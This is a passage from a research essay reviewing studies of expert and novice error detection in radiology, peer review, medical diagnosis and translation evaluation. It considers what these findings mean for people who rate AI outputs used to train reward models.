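About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The radiologist had therefore looked at the nodule in about 70% of the misses.

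The boundary between the last two types is unreliable. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. How common each type is also depends on the task. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally thought that the three types are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small share in one study of lung CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of slices. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, there were almost no search errors, and most misses were recognition errors.

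Experience also seems to change the kinds of errors people make. In a comparison of 17 expert, 17 intermediate and 16 novice readers of chest images, the experts missed the smallest share of nodules. Their misses tended to be decision errors, while the intermediate group tended to make recognition errors and the novices search errors. If this pattern holds more widely, people first learn where to look and then how to recognise what they see, and the errors that remain are mostly misjudgements.

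Even experienced radiologists can miss many abnormalities. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported on an experiment in which they looked for 157 nodules in lung CT scans. The best reader found 114 and the worst found 47. The worst reader looked near only 100 of the nodules, so about half of that reader's misses came from not looking in the right place. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams, mainly because of how they inspect the image rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

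The same three failures can happen with text. A physician rating a chatbot's answer might skip the sentence with the wrong dose, read it without registering the number, or notice the number and decide it is acceptable. Medical knowledge helps most with the third failure and doesn't help if the physician never read the sentence.

### Peer reviewers miss most planted errors

Scientific peer review is closer to rating a long AI answer, since the reviewer reads a whole document and decides what to object to. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper.

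On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. They most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the study had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

These figures probably understate what some reviewers could find, because a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws may see no point in listing the rest. But this can't fully explain the figures, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation.

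Two reviewers who each found a random 30% of the errors would together find 51%. These reviewers seem to have tended to miss the same errors, so two of them together would find fewer.

The trial originally tested reviewer training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes its three groups: some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group got neither. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

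All three test papers in the BMJ trial contained serious planted errors, so the trial could not show how often trained reviewers would object to sound work. They may have reported more errors partly because they were better at spotting them and partly because they were more willing to object.

Reviewers' readiness to object also depends on what a paper concludes. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reviewers detected more errors in the version that found no difference and gave the positive version higher scores for its methods, although the methods were identical. A reviewer's hit rate can therefore vary with a paper's conclusion, perhaps because people check more carefully when the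 result is disappointing.

### When novices catch more

People with no reviewing experience can catch far more errors than established reviewers when told exactly what to check. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each checked one manuscript using a tool that listed what the report should contain, such as how patients were assigned to groups and what harms patients suffered. They also used the tool to check whether the main outcome matched the one registered in advance. Pairs of experienced specialists supplied the correct answers.

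Chauvin and colleagues compared these novices' assessments with the comments the journals' own reviewers had already made on the same manuscripts. The d′ values below are calculated from the published hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| | Novices with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | | |
| Hit rate | 86% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.36 | −0.10 |
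| **Switched main outcome** | | |
| Hit rate | 61% | 11% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.02 | 0.83 |

When judging whether information was missing, the novices were stricter than the usual reviewers but also much better at telling incomplete sections from complete ones. The usual reviewers were no more likely to complain about incomplete sections than complete ones.

For switched outcomes, the novices' hit rate was more than five times that of the usual reviewers, but their sensitivity (d′) was only slightly better. The novices caught more mostly because they raised more objections in general. The usual reviewers rarely raised this problem but were usually right when they did. The estimates are imprecise, and the small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

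The comparison is also an unfair test of the usual reviewers' skill, because nobody had asked them to check these items and the researchers counted silence as approval. Many could probably have spotted the gaps if they had looked for them. But a rater who sees an AI answer and a comment box is in much the same position, so the 20% may be a better guide to what an expert will report unprompted than to what an expert can find.

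### How the advantage depends on the error

Two more studies help to compare error types because they gave the same task to people with more and less experience. In *Don't blink*, 90 physicians read a radiology report containing a passage that did not belong. Some saw part of an eye exam, and others saw a quote from a television show. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, medical students and anaesthesiologists watched a video of simulated surgery and reported anything abnormal. The unusual events included a movement of the patient's head and a leak in a catheter.

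| What was wrong | Less experienced people who objected | More experienced people who objected |
|---|---|---|
| False or circular step in a short proof (Inglis and Alcock) | 48% | 100% |
| Missing reason in a short proof (Inglis and Alcock) | 78% | 58% |
| Stray text in a radiology report (*Don’t blink*) | 43% | 61% |
| Head movement during surgery (*Inattentional blindness in medicine*) | 83% | 42% |
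| Leaking catheter during surgery (*Inattentional blindness in medicine*) | 39% | 23% |

Experts' largest measured lead over novices was 52 percentage points, on errors of principle in the proof study. The critical-care findings are consistent with this, since only someone who knows how the parts of a case should fit together can see an error that spans the whole case.

Experts' lead over novices is smaller and less certain for local slips, such as a wrong number or a misplaced sentence. Senior physicians noticed the stray text more often than residents by 17 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. The content of the text mattered far more. 75% of physicians noticed the television quote, but only 22% noticed the eye exam, which seems less out of place in a medical document.

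None of these studies shows that experts reliably catch more omissions than novices. The mathematicians were, if anything, more forgiving of missing reasons than the students, and the journals' reviewers seldom mentioned missing information.

The surgery video shows that experience can even be a disadvantage. The anaesthesiologists may have been concentrating on the patient's heart and breathing, their usual responsibility, while the students had less idea of what to ignore. Expert raters may therefore be most likely to miss errors that fall outside their normal job.

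The length of the work probably matters as much as the type of error. The mathematicians scored perfectly on three flawed arguments of no more than nine lines each, and they knew their only task was to judge whether each was valid. In full-length papers, reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors. No study here varied length while keeping the errors the same, so it is unclear how much of the difference length alone explains. But a developer who tests raters on short answers with one clear mistake should expect the same people to miss much more in a ten-page report.

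## When does expertise fail to improve judgement?

Experience improves judgement in some professions and hardly at all in others. Psychologists disagreed for years about how good experts are. Those who studied chess masters and physicists found great skill, while those who studied clinical psychologists and similar professionals found that simple formulas often predicted outcomes better than the experts did. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributed the disagreement to differences in the tasks these experts performed.

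### Livestock judges and stockbrokers

Shanteau found evidence of real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. He then looked for differences between the two groups' work.

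| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are hard to predict |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get none |
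| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |

The last row looks odd, but people who expect mistakes are presumably more likely to look for them and learn from them.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both the list of professions whose experts judge well and the list of those whose experts judge poorly. An auditor may be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. A job title is therefore a poor guide to which judgements a person makes well.

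### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and argue that it depends on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, or observable signs with a stable relationship to the outcome, and the person must have a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

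Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The infections had early signs, and later tests showed the nurses whether they had been right.

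Long-term political forecasting lacks regular cues. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped them much, because there were too few regular patterns to learn.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

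Where cues are weak, people also apply what they know inconsistently. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, compared experts' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. In an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models removed any inconsistency in how a clinician judged identical profiles.

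A reward model also imitates human judges, so it might remove some of their inconsistency in the same way, but it would still reproduce any mistake they made consistently.

### The trouble with baseball scouts

Baseball scouts seem to be a counter-example to the two conditions. They watch many players in a sport with many statistical regularities. Yet Kahneman and Klein, citing Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, note that scouts and managers often neglected important variables and gave too much weight to how a player looked.

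The theory can account for the scouts if it treats practice and feedback as separate conditions. A scout may wait years to learn whether a teenager becomes a good professional, and seldom learns how well an unsigned player would have done. So scouts had ample practice but slow and incomplete feedback. But this defence is a little too easy, because a critic can find something wrong with the feedback in almost any profession after its experts have failed. The conditions are most useful when someone assesses the feedback before testing the experts.

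Shanteau's table fits the scouts more directly, because they predict human behaviour. It fits weather forecasters less well, because they are well calibrated even though the weather changes constantly. Forecasters learn by the next day whether it rained. They are less successful at predicting hail than at routine forecasts of temperature and rain, perhaps because they get less practice with hail. This suggests that prompt feedback matters more than whether the thing being judged changes.

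### Errors that knowledge makes possible

Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a fairly regular environment, but physicians' knowledge can mislead them even there. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patient with an overactive thyroid who complains of muscle weakness and takes pravastatin, a cholesterol drug. A physician who knows that pravastatin can damage muscles may blame the drug and miss the thyroid disorder. Someone who had never heard of this side effect would not make that particular mistake.

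Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, tested the effect of distracting clues on 72 internal medicine residents. Each resident diagnosed 12 written cases, some with no clue, some with one near the beginning and some with one near the end. In complex cases, residents were right 43% of the time without the clue, 36% with a late clue and 18% with an early one. A physician who rates a chatbot's answer might also be misled if the answer opens with a plausible but irrelevant finding.

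In the 2012 analysis, distracting clues accounted for 21% of the diagnoses residents made quickly and 24% of those made by fourth-year medical students, so the residents' greater knowledge did not make them more distractible. The students already knew enough to be misled, and the residents' extra training gave them little protection when they hurried.

Recent experience can mislead physicians in a similar way. Availability bias is the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily, such as the diagnosis of the last similar patient. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) studied this bias in 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses given for six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they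 rediagnosed those four using a structured procedure called reflection. The table shows average scores out of 4.

| | Cases unlike earlier ones | Cases resembling earlier ones | Resembling cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse when a case resembled one they had just seen. They gave the earlier case's diagnosis twice as often as when they had not seen that case. One explanation is that they had begun to rely on pattern recognition, while the first-year residents had fewer patterns to match.

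Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) described the more experienced group as seasoned, but both groups were trainees, one year apart. Availability bias also doesn't explain why the first-year residents did better on cases that resembled earlier ones than on the others.

Later studies cast doubt on the effect of experience. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used the same method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant availability bias.

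Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no significant bias across their 62 residents either. They also tested how well each resident knew the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases. On the four cases that resembled earlier ones, residents in the less knowledgeable half wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times in the more knowledgeable half. The two halves had practised for about the same time, 3.3 and 3.5 years. So specific knowledge seemed to make residents less prone to the bias, and their years of practice did not reflect how much of that knowledge they had.

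Seniority also made little difference to pathologists' accuracy in one computer-based test. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* reports that first- and second-year residents misdiagnosed 68% of the cases, compared with 65% for a senior group of fellows and recently qualified specialists. The software linked a bias to 44% of the junior group's errors and 51% of the senior group's.

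### Familiar answers and unexpected objects

Chess players who see a good move can fail to find a better one. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked players to find the shortest win in positions with two winning solutions, a familiar one and a shorter, less familiar one. Many experts saw the familiar solution and missed the shorter one, although players of their strength could find it when the familiar solution was not available. The presence of the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

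*Why good thoughts block better ones*, a companion study by the same researchers, tracked players' eyes. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the first. Asking an expert to "check again" may therefore achieve less than the expert believes. The strongest players were the least affected, though.

A rater could make a similar mistake when comparing AI answers. A mathematician who recognises a standard method in answer A may be slow to see that the unusual method in answer B is shorter and equally valid.

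Radiologists can miss a large object that has nothing to do with what they are looking for. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

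None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either, although the radiologists' result is often taken as a warning about experts. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules, compared with 12% for the untrained group. Their training helped greatly with the task they had practised but did little to help them notice something unexpected. The surgery video described earlier, in which students noticed more unusual events than anaesthesiologists, is better evidence that experience can make people less observant.

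### Claiming to know what does not exist

People who consider themselves knowledgeable may claim to recognise invented things. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, including "pre-rated stocks". Those who rated their own financial knowledge more highly claimed to know more about the made-up terms. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made some people feel more expert. They then claimed more familiarity with made-up American places than people who had taken a hard quiz or none.

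The participants were members of the public who felt knowledgeable, so the study does not show that qualified professionals overclaim more than others. Overclaiming is still a risk when people rate AI outputs, because language models sometimes invent citations and technical terms. A rater who feels sure of the subject might accept an invented court case as one they vaguely remember, whereas a less confident rater would look it up.

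Confidence is a limited guide to such mistakes. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell whether an intuition is skilled from how it feels. On a 100-point scale, the residents in Staal and colleagues' study were on average about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But a resident's average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents. A developer could therefore use a rater's confidence in each answer to help judge which of that rater's answers are correct, but would learn very little about which raters are more accurate by comparing their average confidence.

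### Can experts catch these errors by reflecting?

Some researchers reply that experts often have the knowledge to avoid these errors but need a procedure that makes them use it. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes one such procedure. Physicians write down an initial diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. They do the same for alternative diagnoses before deciding.

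In the 2010 experiment, second-year residents' scores on the misleading cases rose from 1.55 to 2.03 after reflection. But no comparison group saw the cases again without reflecting, so some of the gain may have come from seeing them a second time.

The 2012 analysis avoided this problem by using different cases for quick and reflective diagnosis.

| | Quick diagnosis | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
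| **Residents (34)** | | |
| Correct diagnoses | 43% | 52% |
| Errors due to distracting clues | 21% | 12% |
| **Students (50)** | | |
| Correct diagnoses | 24% | 25% |
| Errors due to distracting clues | 24% | 22% |

Residents who reflected were distracted less often and were right more often, but students gained almost nothing from reflecting. Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection works only for people who know which findings separate one disease from another. However, participants in the quick condition were encouraged to hurry to leave time for a word puzzle, so the benefit of reflection over a physician's normal pace could be smaller.

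Pooled results suggest that structured reasoning improves diagnosis modestly. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimated that guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average physician who reflects would do better than about 65% of those who don't. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) found a gain of 0.20 for a wider set of reasoning tools, so the average physician using them would do better than about 58% of those who don't.

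The evidence against reflection is strongest for people with little knowledge. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe et al., 2018) reports that 186 students kept their initial diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse.

People also seldom correct themselves when they can choose which answers to revise. When researchers in Canada invited 47 medical residents to reconsider 16 diagnoses each, the residents changed only 8% of them, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The diagnoses they changed had been less accurate than the rest, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but they left most of their errors uncorrected. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites a study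 of residents diagnosing dengue fever in which even a full reflective procedure did not always correct errors caused by availability bias.

Simply telling people to slow down is even less promising. Staal and colleagues found that residents took 115 seconds on average to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach incorrect ones, probably in part because they found some cases harder. Reflection also takes time. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, Stephen Pauker and John Wong argued that physicians can use it only selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when it was needed.

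Teaching doctors the relevant facts may work better than teaching them about cognitive bias. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues used practice with feedback to train 91 residents in Brazil to compare diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later, the researchers tried to bias each resident towards diagnosing either inflammatory bowel disease, which can cause chronic diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which can cause jaundice. According to AHRQ, a US health research agency, residents without the relevant training were twice as likely to give the biased diagnosis. By contrast, the few studies that checked whether courses about cognitive bias reduced diagnostic errors found no benefit.

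This evidence suggests that reflection helps people use knowledge they already have but doesn't give them new knowledge. Listing the evidence against a first verdict might help a cardiologist avoid some errors when rating a chatbot's answer about heart disease, but it would probably slow a lay rater down without making the rating much more accurate.

### What rating work teaches

People who rate AI outputs rarely get the feedback they need to become skilled at it. A physician who prescribes the wrong dose may hear from a pharmacist or see the patient get worse. If the same physician approves an AI answer with the wrong dose, the approval goes into a dataset and the physician will probably never learn of the mistake.

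Some raters get feedback from reviewers, but it is usually just another opinion. Raters who earn approval by agreeing with their colleagues will get better at predicting what those colleagues think. If everyone on a project prefers confident answers, this feedback could strengthen the preference, much as the typhoid physician came to trust his intuition because his unwashed hands infected the patients he predicted would fall ill.

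The tasks also vary too much for raters to get steady practice. Katya, the contractor described earlier, wrote ideal answers for two days on one project and then judged the tone of conversations on another. Even on a stable project, the cues can change. If wrong answers tend to sound hesitant, raters may learn to treat hesitation as a warning sign. If training then discourages hesitant wording, the next version of the model may make the same mistakes in confident prose. Raters who defer to a machine because it is a machine would be even less likely to notice these mistakes.

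So raters depend mostly on skills they developed elsewhere, and a credential is only indirect evidence of those skills. A medical licence, for example, does not certify that someone can find one false sentence in a 600-word answer. Research on expertise has a similar problem, as Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making*, because some studies choose experts by credentials or reputation rather than by superior performance.

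People's professions can also affect how they use a rating scale. Brauer et al. (2004) found that experts whose job is to reach overall verdicts gave more extreme evaluations than experts whose job is to explain features to others. Two equally knowledgeable raters, such as a film critic and a film teacher, might therefore give the same AI-written review quite different scores.

### Where experts should have an advantage

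Experts should have the largest advantage when an answer contains reliable signs of quality, reading those signs takes specialised knowledge, and their profession has given them prompt feedback on the same kind of judgement. If any of these conditions is missing, the advantage should shrink. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* makes the related prediction that the gap between experts and novices should be widest for problems with a moderate amount of structure and narrow at both extremes. Novices can also follow a clear procedure when a task has one, and experts have little to guide them when it has almost no structure.

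The table applies this reasoning to some typical rating tasks. Its entries are predictions from the theory, and they assume that lay raters have no outside help.

| Rating task | Expected expert advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code handle unusual inputs correctly? | Large | Programmers see their own code fail and learn why |
| Does this short proof contain a false step? | Large | Mathematicians can settle the question and often correct one another |
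| Is this drug dose safe for the patient described? | Large | Clear standards exist, and colleagues catch many mistakes at work |
| Does the answer stay under 200 words and use the requested headings? | Little | Anyone can check |
| Which of two explanations will a patient understand better? | Little | Physicians seldom test what patients understood |
| Which job applicant will perform better in five years? | Little | Cues are weak, and recruiters never see how rejected applicants would have done |
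| Which share price forecast is more likely to be right? | Little or none | Public information contains almost no reliable cues |

A single answer can contain several of these tasks. For example, Mercor sought financial advisers to audit a model's retirement plans. An adviser should be much better than a lay rater at noticing that a plan breaks a tax rule, but probably not at judging whether the recommended shares will rise. If the adviser gives the whole plan one score, the reward model is trained on that score without any information about which part of it came from expertise.

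## How far apart are experts and lay raters when they judge the same AI outputs?

Experts and lay raters can differ by a few percentage points or prefer opposite texts. The longest record of such comparisons is in machine translation, where researchers have repeatedly had professional translators and other bilingual people judge the same output. More recent studies cover fiction and emotional support.

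### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, a standard they called human parity. They based the claim on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, who scored sentences one at a time from 0 to 100. The scores for the human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

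Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, gave the same translations to two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who worked on language technology but had no translation qualifications. For each sentence, all five ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations, and could see the sentences before and after it. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, with higher scores for better translations. The table covers the sentences originally written in Chinese.

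| Translation | Professional translators (2) | Bilingual researchers (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals and the researchers both ranked the human translation first, but its lead over Microsoft's was statistically significant only among the professionals. The researchers recognised the obvious difference in quality, between Microsoft's translation and Google's, fairly well, and the gap in their judgments was 69% as large as the professionals' gap. They recognised the subtler difference between the human translation and Microsoft's much less well, with a gap only 37% as large. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 among the researchers.

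Five raters is a very small sample, though, and the two groups differed in language background as well as training. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging text in their second language, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker.

The original test also favoured the machine for a reason unrelated to the raters. Half of its Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores using only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher. Including the translated sentences had hidden a difference that the crowd workers did detect.

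Professional translators also missed differences when they judged single sentences. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professionals whether a human translation or Microsoft's machine translation was more accurate. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%.

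In one article about a festival in Hong Kong, the machine translation rendered the name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the headline and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next sentence. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong. The critical-care physicians described earlier were best at detecting errors that span a whole case, and professional translators likewise need to see the whole text to detect errors of that kind.

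Professionals didn't always read carefully. Läubli and colleagues included some translations with the words shuffled into nonsense, and one professional did so badly on these that the researchers discarded that person's ratings of whole articles.

More claims of parity followed in 2019 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition between systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) tested three of these claims. Translators and non-translators, all proficient in both languages, compared the best machine translation with a human one. The table leaves out ties.

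| Direction | Translators: preferred human / machine | Non-translators: preferred human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 37% / 35% (2 people) | 37% / 42% (3 people) |
| English to Russian | 42% / 34% (4 people) | 46% / 36% (2 people) |
| German to English | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% (2 people) | 19% / 66% (1 person) |

Neither group had a significant preference between the human and machine translations for English to German, and both preferred the human translation for English to Russian. They disagreed only on German to English, where one non-translator's preferences could explain the result. That result also depended on the choice of human translation, since the two translators no longer had a significant preference when Toral used a second one.

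Expertise probably explains part of the gap between lay raters and experts, but the choice of text and the amount of context also mattered.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, that separated the effect of the raters from that of their instructions. They took ten translations of each text, some human and some from systems in the 2020 WMT competition. Crowd workers scored every segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6, and six professional translators used the same scale. Six other professionals marked individual errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework.

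An MQM rater highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and decides how severe it is. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, errors add points to a segment's score, so lower scores are better. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it is a minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Raters can also label an issue as a matter of personal preference, which adds nothing. A segment with one mistranslation that changes the meaning and two awkward phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

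These are some of the average scores for English to German.

| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals (MQM error points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Freely reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers were more lenient, giving the worst machine translation a higher score than the professionals gave the best one. Leniency alone matters little when raters choose between two answers.

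The more serious difference is that the two groups ranked the translations in different orders. Linguists had produced the reworded translation by changing the vocabulary and sentence structure of an existing translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The crowd workers scored it below the best machine translation, whereas the professionals scored it above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, but the professionals ranked both human translations at the top.

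Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. This resembles the physics novices' reliance on surface features. Raters can see from the wording that a literal translation matches its source, but they have to understand both sentences to see that a free translation means the same thing.

The crowd workers and the first group of professionals used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the gap between them, but differences in knowledge or effort could. Changing the professionals' method had less effect, as those who used the simple scale and those who used MQM ranked the systems in mostly the same order. But their judgements of individual segments matched much less closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Reward models learn from individual judgements, so the method matters more for them than for ranking systems.

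This study also used professionals' ratings as the standard, so any disagreement counted against the crowd workers. But the gap reflects more than taste. Most of the major errors were mistranslations, and MQM raters must mark the exact words they object to, so anyone who reads both languages can check their judgments.

### Professional skill or more time?

By 2026, WMT was using a simpler method called error span annotation. Annotators highlight errors and label each one minor or major, without MQM's categories, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that in the 2026 evaluation, 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. Elsewhere, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used professional annotators who followed guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues, while *Ladders in Chaos*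 (2026) used unpaid native speakers, including students and university workers.

Better translations have made errors harder to find, and raters who work fast miss most of them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. WMT's annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. In-house evaluators, working from nearly the same instructions, spent about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need any background in translation.

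Thirteen professional translators then used a more detailed protocol. They spent over six minutes per segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors in each. They found almost the same number of major errors as the in-house evaluators (1.74 compared with 1.68), but the two groups often marked different passages.

These professionals scored the best machine translation higher than the human one for accuracy (83.7 to 80.8 out of 100) but lower for fluency (84.1 to 87.1). This mixed result makes it less likely that the professionals in earlier studies preferred human translations out of loyalty to their trade.

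Annotators who mark more errors are not necessarily right more often. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a second study involving some of the same researchers, addressed this with 600 English-to-Russian translations, using the annotations of two professional translators as the standard. The researchers scored a third professional translator, bilingual assessors with no formal translation training, and WMT's own annotators against that standard.

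| | Professional translators | Bilingual assessors | WMT annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors found | 65% | 56% | 27% |
| Marked severe errors that matched the standard | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| Picked the better of two translations | 75% | 68% | 43% |
| Median time per segment | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | about 68 seconds |

The professionals and the assessors used the same protocol and training materials. The professionals found more severe errors, and their objections were at least as likely to match the standard, so they were more sensitive to errors and not just readier to object. When choosing between two translations, they led by about seven percentage points, roughly a quarter of the 27-point gap between Ines and Paul, the two invented reviewers in the first section. With only 300 pairs, chance could account for several of the seven points.

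Effort may explain some of the rest. The professionals took almost three times as long, earned about twice as much per hour and had passed a test of careful editing before they were hired. But their extra time may partly result from skill, because a reader who notices more problems needs longer to examine and record them.

The gap between the assessors and WMT's annotators was much larger, at 29 points for severe errors. Translation training can't explain the gap, since neither group had any. The groups differed in time, instructions and possibly language ability, and the study can't separate the effects of these. The severe errors that WMT's annotators marked matched the standard as often as the assessors' did, so the annotators weren't marking errors at random. They chose the better translation 43% of the time, which may be partly due to ties, since someone who marks no errors in either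 translation hasn't picked one.

Showing assessors two translations of the same text together, rather than one at a time, also raised the share of severe errors they found from 50% to 56%. That six-point difference is more than half the gap between assessors and professionals.

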